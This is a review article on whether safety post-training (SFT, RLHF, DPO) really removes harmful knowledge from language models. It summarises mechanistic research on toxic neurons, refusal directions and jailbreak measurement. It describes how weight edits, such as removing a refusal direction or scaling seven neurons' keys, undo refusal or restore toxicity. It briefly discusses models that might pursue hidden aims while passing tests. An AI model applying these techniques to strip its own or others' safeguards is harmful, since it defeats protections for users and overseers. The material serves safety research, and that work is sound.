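# Limits of correcting AI values after training: what safety training leaves inside a model and how attackers can reach it

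## How models are corrected after training, and the argument that this is not enough

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad steps. They first train the model on an enormous body of writing, then train it further, on much less material, to act as a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. People disagree about how much the second step accomplishes. It may change the model's knowledge and tendencies, or it may only suppress them in a way that someone with the right access can undo.

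### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model reads text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Developers use next-token prediction because, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains, doing it accurately requires many other abilities. For example, a model needs some method of multiplying to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the manner it began, even if the text is a threatening letter.

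Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and three methods have dominated its use for safety. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the replies in a collection of example conversations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the score that the model's own replies receive from a second model, which has learned to predict which of two replies people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on such pairs of replies, without a second model, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

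Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is similar to pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists settings for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, in which SFT and the late part of base training both use cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalizes giving the true next token a low probability. The difference is that SFT counts only the assistant's tokens. Developers usually run several methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model family from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI, puts SFT first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Some companies also train for character. Anthropic keeps a written constitution for its Claude models, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes how the constitution's principles are used in generating training data.

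Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of an intermediate stage called midtraining, and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than one percent of the total. Only part of post-training concerns safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) post-trained their own models on the Olmo 3 conversation mix, where about 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations were safety examples, as were 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs that followed. These proportions make it natural to worry that the correction is shallow, but they don't establish that it is, because a token of post-training may well change behaviour more than a token of pretraining does.

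Post-hoc correction is any change developers make after pretraining to align a model's behaviour with human values. It includes the three methods above and later repairs such as unlearning, which is post-training meant to remove particular knowledge.

### What there is to change inside a model

A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The model combines these weights with the text it is given to compute more numbers, called activations, which differ from text to text. "How do I kill a frozen program?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" share most of their words but produce different activations. A representation is the pattern by which activations encode a concept, in this case whether the request is harmful.

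The pattern is often simple. In a toy model with only two activations, many harmful requests might average (5, 2) and many harmless ones (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 0), so the direction for harmfulness lies along the first activation. A new request with activations (4.5, 7) is far towards the harmful end, whatever the 7 represents. Real models compute thousands of activations for each token at each of many layers, and a direction combines all the activations in a layer, but researchers can find it by the same subtraction. They can also shift the activations along a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which tests whether the model uses that direction.

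### The argument in four premises

For ordinary users the correction works. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) grants that chatbots of its day rarely produced clearly harmful replies in normal use, and then insists that the problem of aligning a model with human values also includes preventing people from repurposing it maliciously. The case against post-hoc correction starts there. Its parts lie scattered over many papers, and set in order they come to this:

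1. Pretraining teaches a model harmful knowledge and harmful patterns of behaviour.
2. Post-hoc correction leaves them largely in place.
3. What holds them back is small or narrow: a few weights, one direction, or a habit that covers only some kinds of input.
4. An attacker with enough access can therefore remove it or get round it.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that harmful knowledge learned in pretraining cannot be erased and that alignment makes only local regions of the model safe.

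Premise 1 is the least controversial. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) observe in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that the text developers collect for pretraining contains enough bad conduct for the resulting model to reproduce it. But developers choose that text, so the premise need not hold for every model.

The evidence on premise 2 is mixed. Marks and colleagues report that tools for reading a base model's representations usually still work on the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training reuses most of them. But reused representations may also be the easiest to interpret, they caution, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which weights were deleted from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3. After pretraining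 and SFT, most of the reduction in harmful replies that deletion could achieve depended on refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, deletion could also damage the model's ability to produce harmful replies, beyond its effect on refusal. Alignment training had therefore reorganized something deeper than refusal, but the mechanism for producing harmful replies, though distinct from the rest of the model, was still there.

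How long a correction lasts also depends on the method. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained bad behaviour into two kinds of model, suppressed it by several methods, and then trained the models further to see whether it came back. After SFT it often came back easily. A reinforcement learning method that made the model practise recovering from half-finished bad replies held up better in most settings, though plain SFT lasted longer under heavy retraining in one setting where the behaviour had a known trigger. The results are evidence that post-hoc corrections are not all equally shallow. They are weaker evidence about habits a model absorbed over trillions of tokens, because the bad behaviour in these models came from a short bout of fine-tuning.

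*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects the findings that supporters of premise 3 usually cite: safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons, and may run through a single direction. The more general idea behind these findings is the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and later training only selects how to present them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made this measurable. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how short the program can be if it may call on a pretrained model. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. If so little information can bring out an ability, a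 similarly small amount might hide one or uncover it again. But this is an extrapolation, since none of the tasks concerned safety, and they write of "adapting" models to avoid the safety sense of "aligning". They also found that post-training shortens the necessary program by several orders of magnitude, which is a large effect for training that the hypothesis treats as superficial.

Wolf and colleagues turned the step from premise 2 to premise 4 into a theorem about prompts. They write the probabilities that a model gives to texts as a mixture,

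P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

in which P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then shifts the weights as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses: each sentence that P₋ would produce more readily than P₊ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋. If the two parts stay distinguishable by some minimum amount per sentence, a long enough prompt brings the model as close to P₋ as one likes, provided α is above zero. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand thus doubles that part of the length and achieves nothing more. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so the theorem's weak point is unlikely to be α. It is the assumption that a real model splits into two such parts and that they remain distinguishable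 however long the prompt becomes.

With open weights, premise 4 is almost trivially true, because anyone who can train a model can teach it harmful things from scratch. A successful attack therefore supports the argument only if it took much less effort than teaching the same thing to a model that had never learned it.

### Knowledge, recognition and disposition

"Them" in premise 2 covers several things that could survive separately, including knowledge, such as how a toxin works, and the ability to recognize harm. Some of what survives may be useful to developers. A model that has lost its refusals may still represent a request as harmful while it complies. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) uses this possibility as the starting point for a defence: if recognition survives an attack, developers may be able to tie refusal to it more firmly.

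Dispositions are the hardest of the three to define. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as deceiving when it is advantageous, and a model can have extensive knowledge of deception without having that tendency. Tice and colleagues offer a workable definition with their "alignment prior", the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character, such as an AI assistant. They gave models different priors by varying the pretraining text about AI, and found that identical post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

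The argument can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that unaligned values survive safety training, so a model without its restraints would pursue harmful goals on its own. The weak reading is that only capabilities survive, behind a refusal that an attacker can remove. The model would then be something like a reference work that answers anyone's questions, and it would be dangerous when people ask it for dangerous things.

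Marks and colleagues think a language model can simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe a range of views on whether the underlying model also has aims of its own. At one end is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after an internet meme of an alien creature in a friendly mask, which holds that the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. At the other end is the view that the model is like an operating system, with no aims of its own, and that any goals belong to the character it runs. The LessWrong post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* connects the shoggoth view to an older fear in AI safety, that a model might pursue its own objectives while performing well in training and tests. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for.

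The strong reading could be true even if the model is not a shoggoth, because even a neutral engine can still simulate the villains it learned. If the model can play a villain but normally doesn't, whether that villain counts as a surviving value is partly a matter of definition. Researchers can test how readily the model takes on the role without being asked. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, normally can't show this, because the attacker has asked for the behavior. If a model gives instructions for a weapon when asked for them, that is evidence only for the weak reading.

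The readings also differ on who could cause harm. If only capabilities survive safety training, the danger comes from attackers, but if values survive too, a careless customer who fine-tunes a model for some harmless purpose might bring them back by accident.

### How much access an attacker has

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker, including insiders and people who tamper with software supply chains. Three levels of access matter most for the argument here.

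A person with prompt access only can send text and read the replies. The provider keeps the model and can limit the number of requests, filter the output and close accounts. A fine-tuning service also lets the customer upload training data, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and hosts the result. The provider can screen the data and test the new model before anyone uses it, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can craft data that passes the screening. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then train it on whatever they like or edit its activations directly, with no provider watching.

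Hossain and colleagues point out that safeguards which act during or after fine-tuning depend on someone controlling that process, so an open-weight model needs its protection built in before release. The model may refuse dangerous requests, or it may lack the knowledge to answer them. The four premises are about refusal, and they don't apply to missing knowledge to the extent that it is really missing.

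Tests that only prompt a model can also mislead about how it will behave after further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that no amount of prompting can distinguish a model that will stay aligned after an update from one that a single training step, even on benign data, would make misaligned. The proof shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are.

### How researchers measure an attack

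The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. Many studies count a request as fulfilled if any one of several attempts works, which raises the rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1 percent, 90 attempts bring the rate to about 60 percent, with no improvement in the attack.

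An attack's measured success rate depends even more on how replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0 percent when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7 percent when another language model judged whether the reply was of any use. In a check of 50 replies from one of the attacked models, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

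The stricter judge followed the criteria of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built to deal with this problem. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

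(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant reply with no useful content. A compliant reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On the same 0-to-1 scale, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT overstated it by an average of 0.01.

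They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable. Attacks that change the weights can do the same, so Hossain and colleagues count such an attack only if the model keeps at least 90 percent of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

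## How safety training leaves earlier capabilities in place

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial chatbot could do before its safety training, so they can't easily check the claim that this training leaves harmful knowledge and behaviour in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by studying models small and artificial enough that they knew what each one had learned. Their paper introduced the idea that fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's earlier capabilities.

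### The wrapper

Fine-tuning could delete a capability that the new task doesn't require, strengthen a different one that the model then uses instead, or add a small transformation on top. To tell these possibilities apart, Jain and colleagues needed a definition of capability that didn't depend on the model's final answer. They define a model as having a capability if a simple linear readout of the activations at some layer gives the right result, even if the model outputs something else.

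In one version of their main experiment, a small model learned during pretraining to count how often a letter occurs in a string, and the letter was nearly always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b"s instead, on strings rigged to contain exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could therefore answer correctly by counting the "a"s as before and adding one, and this "add one" step is the wrapper. This method gives the correct answer, 5, for a string with four "a"s and five "b"s, but it also gives 5 for a string with four "a"s and nine "b"s. The fine-tuned model did indeed do well only on the rigged strings.

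Jain and colleagues looked for the original ability to count "a"s in several ways. When they deleted between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons, the model began to count "a"s again and got worse at its new task. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, could still recover the number of "a"s from the intermediate layers. They also retrained the model on its original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. It regained perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had only ever learned to count "b"s took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights). If the original pretraining had included plenty of "b"s, so that no shortcut was necessary, 100 to 1,000 steps were enough.

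The old capability did not always remain intact. At the higher of the two fine-tuning learning rates, the probes became noticeably less accurate in the models that had seen few "b"s in pretraining. Even this higher rate was only a tenth of the average pretraining rate. How much of a capability remains depends partly on how hard developers train against it. Developers who want to preserve a model's general abilities therefore have a reason to train gently.

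A test by Jain and colleagues on small language models that write children's stories came closer to safety training. They pretrained the models to include particular features on request, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of their methods cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same as for a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps the share was 56 percent for the model that had written twists before and 31 percent for the control, and after 300 steps it was 69 percent against 44 percent. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Because the control could also learn to write twists, only the difference in speed shows that some of the earlier capability had survived. Their other methods are less informative because they still left twists in 31 to 69 percent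 of the stories.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports a similar pattern for a useful skill, entity tracking (keeping track of the things a text mentions and what happens to them). Fine-tuning on mathematics made models better at this by improving a mechanism the original model already had. However, neither study involved a model that had learned to refuse anything, and the letter-counting task was designed to offer a shortcut.

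### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied the question in a model trained on natural text, using DPO, an alignment method that developers use in practice. They focused on toxicity, such as insults and obscenities, mainly in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights and 24 layers. The model computes 1,024 activations for each token at each layer.

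They first had to find how the model represents toxicity. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe's input was the model's final-layer activations, averaged over each comment. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly, and its weights define a direction in activation space that runs from harmless to toxic.

The next step was to find the parts of the model that push activations along this direction. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in GPT-2 medium consists of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector **k**, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector **v**, which it adds to the activations when it does. For incoming activations **x**, the output of the MLP is the sum over all its neurons:

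MLP(**x**) = Σᵢ σ(**x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

The dot product **x** · **k**ᵢ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. A neuron therefore contributes a lot when **x** points in a similar direction to its key, and almost nothing when **x** points away from it.

Each value vector makes certain tokens more probable, and researchers can list them. Lee and colleagues examined the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One vector's most strongly promoted tokens included "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and several other vectors promoted mostly obscenities. To test whether these vectors affected GPT-2's output, they gave the model 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic continuations and scored the results with an automated toxicity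 detector. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the final activations lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305.

The DPO training used 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was its output when steered towards toxicity with the probe. Training levelled off after about 6,700 pairs. The toxicity score had fallen to 0.208, and the model had become only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Given the word "Holy", the original GPT-2 ranked an expletive as the most likely next word. After DPO, "cow" ranked first, but the expletive still ranked fourth.

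Training hardly changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared each set of weights before and after training, including the toxic value vectors, and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every case, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. This similarity alone is limited evidence that the earlier capability remained, because the same small changes more than halved the model's toxicity. The more important finding is that training reduced toxicity by making the toxic neurons less active, while leaving them in place with almost the same value vectors.

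A toy example with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key **k** = (1, −1) and the value **v** = (5, 10), and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. A prompt produces the activations **x** = (3, 2.8).

- Before training, **x** · **k** = 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. The neuron is active and adds 0.2 × (5, 10) = (1, 2), which pushes the model towards an insult.
- Training makes earlier layers shift the activations by (−0.2, 0.2), so they are now (2.8, 3). The dot product is 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, and the neuron adds nothing.

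Each activation has changed by about 7 percent, but the neuron's key and value are the same. Lee and colleagues call such a shift an offset. They found that DPO had given GPT-2 an offset that moves activations out of the regions where toxic neurons respond.

The offset came from very small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still produced it because GPT-2's version of σ gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. Since most neurons are inactive at any moment, the model multiplies most of the changes by a small negative number, which reverses them, and together they add up to the offset.

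If the toxic neurons still work, it should be possible to bring the toxicity back without any training. Lee and colleagues did this by lengthening the key vectors of seven toxic neurons, an edit that requires access to the weights. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about where it had started. In the toy example this edit would achieve nothing, because lengthening the key leaves a negative dot product negative. But if another prompt's dot product had only fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, tripling the key's length would restore it exactly. The edit's success therefore suggests that DPO had weakened many toxic activations but left them positive.

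They repeated the study on Llama 2 7B, a model about twenty times as large, and found a different mechanism. In this model, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. DPO had reduced both numbers for the toxic neurons, and there was no sign of the offset seen in GPT-2. Reversing the change was also less successful. DPO had cut the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138, and the two edits they tried raised it only to 0.217 and 0.244, less than half the way back.

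These results differ from the wrapper picture in that DPO spread its changes over the whole of GPT-2, whereas the wrapper sat in a handful of neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the training objective explains this difference. DPO penalizes a model for departing too far from its original probabilities, which would favour many tiny changes over a few large ones. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

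### Why a few toxic neurons are not the whole explanation

The account of GPT-2 contains two separate claims, that the toxic neurons survive DPO and that DPO reduces toxicity by quieting them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested the second claim and found it incomplete. Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, also co-wrote this paper.

They used activation patching: they ran the original model, before DPO, but set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieting the toxic neurons were the main mechanism, patching them alone should have produced most of the fall in toxicity. The table gives the toxicity scores for the four models they studied. These scores come from a different detector, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

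| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 percent in Mistral, and about 3 percent in Llama and Gemma. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the work, had put the share at 31.8 percent. Lee and colleagues had developed the original explanation for GPT-2, where it accounted for more of the effect than in the other models but still less than half.

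The rest comes from small shifts across all the neurons. A neuron's value vector can point towards toxicity or away from it, and its activation can be positive or slightly negative, which gives the four groups in the table. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away, but only in 52 to 58 percent of neurons, depending on the model. The others shifted in the opposite direction and cancelled out most of this effect, leaving the net reduction in toxicity.

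When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups of neurons together, toxicity fell about as much as it did under DPO, and in two of the models it fell further. Some reduction was expected, because they had included only neurons whose shift reduced toxicity. In a better test, they tried to imitate DPO without using any information from the trained model. They changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by one percent each, in the direction their theory predicted. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same score as DPO, although the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones somewhat less well.

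This re-analysis supports the claim that the toxic neurons survive DPO. In all four models, the value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The edit to seven neurons in GPT-2 also still shows that those neurons can make the model toxic again. It doesn't show that DPO worked by suppressing them, because a model can become less toxic in many ways, and turning up a few strong neurons may outweigh all of them.

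The re-analysis has mixed implications for the argument against post-hoc correction. It counts against the idea that a model is always restrained by a small component that an attacker could remove. Yang and colleagues still conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model might expose them, but they did not test such disruptions. One could also argue the opposite, that a change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons has no single point of failure. Which view is right depends on whether the many small shifts have something in common that an attacker could reverse all at once.

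### Evidence from larger models

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that safety training leaves a model's earlier capabilities in place. They trained Llama 2 7B with direct preference optimization (DPO) on general data about helpful and harmless replies, then compared its final-layer activations on the same prompts before and after training. The activations shifted in nearly the same direction for every prompt, with cosine similarities to the average shift mostly well above 0.9. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the trained model's activations, its alignment and safety scores returned most of the way to the base model's. They conclude that DPO teaches models how to behave, not what to believe.

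The result fits with the neuron-level findings, because thousands of neurons can each contribute a little to one common direction. But it says less about belief than Raina and colleagues suggest. The final layer is the last step before the model chooses a token. If the shift there is the same for every prompt, then subtracting it will reproduce the base model's choices almost automatically, whatever DPO did to the layers before. Their mathematical argument also has a gap. It starts from the fact that the model's preference for one token over another is

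log P(preferred) − log P(rejected) = **h** · (**e**₊ − **e**₋),

where **h** stands for the final activations and **e**₊ and **e**₋ are the vectors with which the model scores the two tokens. Training on this pair pushes **h** along **e**₊ − **e**₋. Another pair of tokens has another difference, however, so as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out, the equation doesn't imply one direction shared by all examples. That requires a further approximation, and the support for it is the measured similarity of the shifts.

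Researchers also disagree about where in the model the change occurs. *Alignment may be localized* describes a small study of Llama 3.2 1B in which researchers swapped activations between the base model and its instruction-tuned version, one layer at a time, on 80 pairs of replies. The preference for better replies depended mostly on a few middle layers, and a small number of directions accounted for nearly all of it. Raina and colleagues found that the change was simplest, and closest to a single direction, in the upper layers of their model. Both studies found a compact change, but they used different models and measurements, so their results don't establish where it occurs.

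The best evidence about knowledge, which none of the above addresses directly, comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the developers' fully post-trained releases, a more realistic comparison than one with a single round of DPO. To locate a fact, the researchers gave a model a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from a true statement about Paris. If the replacement changed the model's verdict from false to true, that position carried the relevant knowledge. The maps of these positions were almost identical for the base and post-trained versions of Llama, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on every set of statements.

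Activations from the base model also nearly always worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into the post-trained model, so the old representations were still usable. The reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new representations and not just a thin wrapper. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, but the direction associated with refusal changed. The facts they tested were harmless ones about cities, numbers and translations, which post-training doesn't train a model to withhold. Dangerous facts seem likely to persist in the same way, but the researchers didn't test any.

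There is also evidence that ordinary DPO does some damage to what it suppresses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that new toxicity probes trained on a model after DPO reached an AUC of 0.770. This means they rated a random toxic text above a random harmless one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead used a probe's verdicts to choose the preferred replies, new probes scored at least 0.926, though the model remained somewhat more toxic than after ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO therefore made toxicity harder to read from the activations without erasing it.

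Findings about how DPO suppresses toxicity may not apply to other kinds of harm, such as how post-training holds back dangerous knowledge. Researchers can trace toxicity to neurons that promote particular words because a single word can be toxic, but no single word makes a reply a usable set of instructions for a weapon. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method resembling one used to unlearn knowledge worked badly on toxicity, which is spread across many layers, and that toxicity needed a separate objective.

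The models in these studies are also small. The largest has 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and the most detailed analyses use the smallest models for practical reasons. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses GPT-2 and Gemma 2B so that it can examine every layer and token. DPO barely changes the weights of either GPT-2 or Llama, but the explanation based on a few toxic neurons did not carry over from GPT-2 to Llama. The broad claim that earlier capabilities survive is therefore more likely to hold for larger models than any particular account of what suppresses them. Even that claim is less certain for models that go through long reinforcement learning after DPO, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues studied such training.

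## How refusal is represented inside a model

Chat models withhold dangerous knowledge mainly by refusing to give it. Refusal is therefore a good test of premise 3, that something small or narrow restrains a model's harmful capabilities. The reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across a great many neurons, but refusal at first looked much simpler.

### Measuring a refusal direction

Researchers find a refusal direction by the method described earlier, subtracting a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They usually record the activations at the last token before the reply begins. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 requests of each kind.

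They then usually divide the difference by its length to keep only its direction. The dot product of a request's activations with this direction measures how far the request lies towards the harmful end. Suppose that in a toy model the harmful average is (7, 9) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (6, 7) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2, near the harmful average's 11.4. One with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, near the harmless average's 1.4.

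The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who applied it in 2024 to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction on which refusal largely depended. When they removed this direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added more of it, the model refused even harmless ones. Removing it had little effect on the models' other abilities. For the models of that time, this was very direct confirmation of premise 3. Edited copies of open models that lack the direction now circulate publicly.

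The direction can control refusal without representing every step that leads to it. To refuse selectively, a model must first judge whether a request is harmful. The direction might represent that judgement or only the decision to refuse. Subtracting one set's average from the other's can't show which, because a safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

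### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, avoided this problem by studying a model's mistakes. They collected plainly worded harmful requests that the model had answered and plainly worded harmless requests that it had refused. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each request and at the last token of the formatting that follows it. At each position, they checked whether the activations for these mistakes were closer to those for harmful requests the model had refused or to those for harmless requests it had answered.

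Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations at the end of the request and again a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting. At the first position, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even if the model was about to answer it. At the second, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so harmful requests that it answered were grouped with harmless ones. The researchers therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. They report that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 0 would mean perpendicular.

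Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone don't show that the two directions carry different information. To test for a difference, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request about making a cake, a model normally answers "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

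In an example that Zhao and colleagues give, the model normally answers "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, which here means that the request is harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", meaning harmless. If the direction represented a judgement of harm, strengthening it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, it pushed the model towards words of refusal even where they were the wrong answer.

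A model can therefore comply with a dangerous request while its activations still represent the request as harmful, so an attacker doesn't always need to disguise what he is asking for. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

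Developers can use the surviving signal to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the model's own harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75 percent of harmful requests that use persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. A provider can run such a detector and cut off replies to the requests it flags, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the detector out.

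The experiments suggest that safety training links a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to a refusal response, and that this link is easier to break than the ability itself. If the model still recognizes harmful requests after the link is broken, that is not evidence that it has kept good values, because a model that aimed at harm would need to recognize them just as much.

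*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of a prompt as harmful. *HARC* (2026) likewise describes jailbreaks as suppressing both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal before the reply begins, and proposes training that ties the two together. These results need not conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who claim only that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal intact. But a detector that relies on that signal will miss the attacks that suppress it.

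### One direction or several

Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones always gives a single direction, however many ways the two sets differ. If the harmful requests more often mention weapons and also more often involve role-play, the direction mixes the two. A successful experiment with that direction therefore shows that it affects refusal, but not that the model uses only one feature.

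Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for separate features involved in refusal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse jailbreaks, which lowered its average StrongREJECT score on them from 0.65 to 0.05, and measured how its activations had shifted. They split the shift into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. In the later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to how a request was framed, such as a hypothetical story or role-play, and some of them raised or lowered the activation along the largest direction.

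In the early layers, the usual refusal direction predicted refusals better than the largest of these directions. Pan and colleagues compared the usual direction with the hundred largest and found almost no similarity to any of them, although the best of the hundred predicted refusals almost as accurately. They conclude that the single direction researchers usually measure is an aggregate of several. However, they point out that their method can only show what the extra training added, so it would miss features the model had already learned in pretraining, such as the recognition of toxic text.

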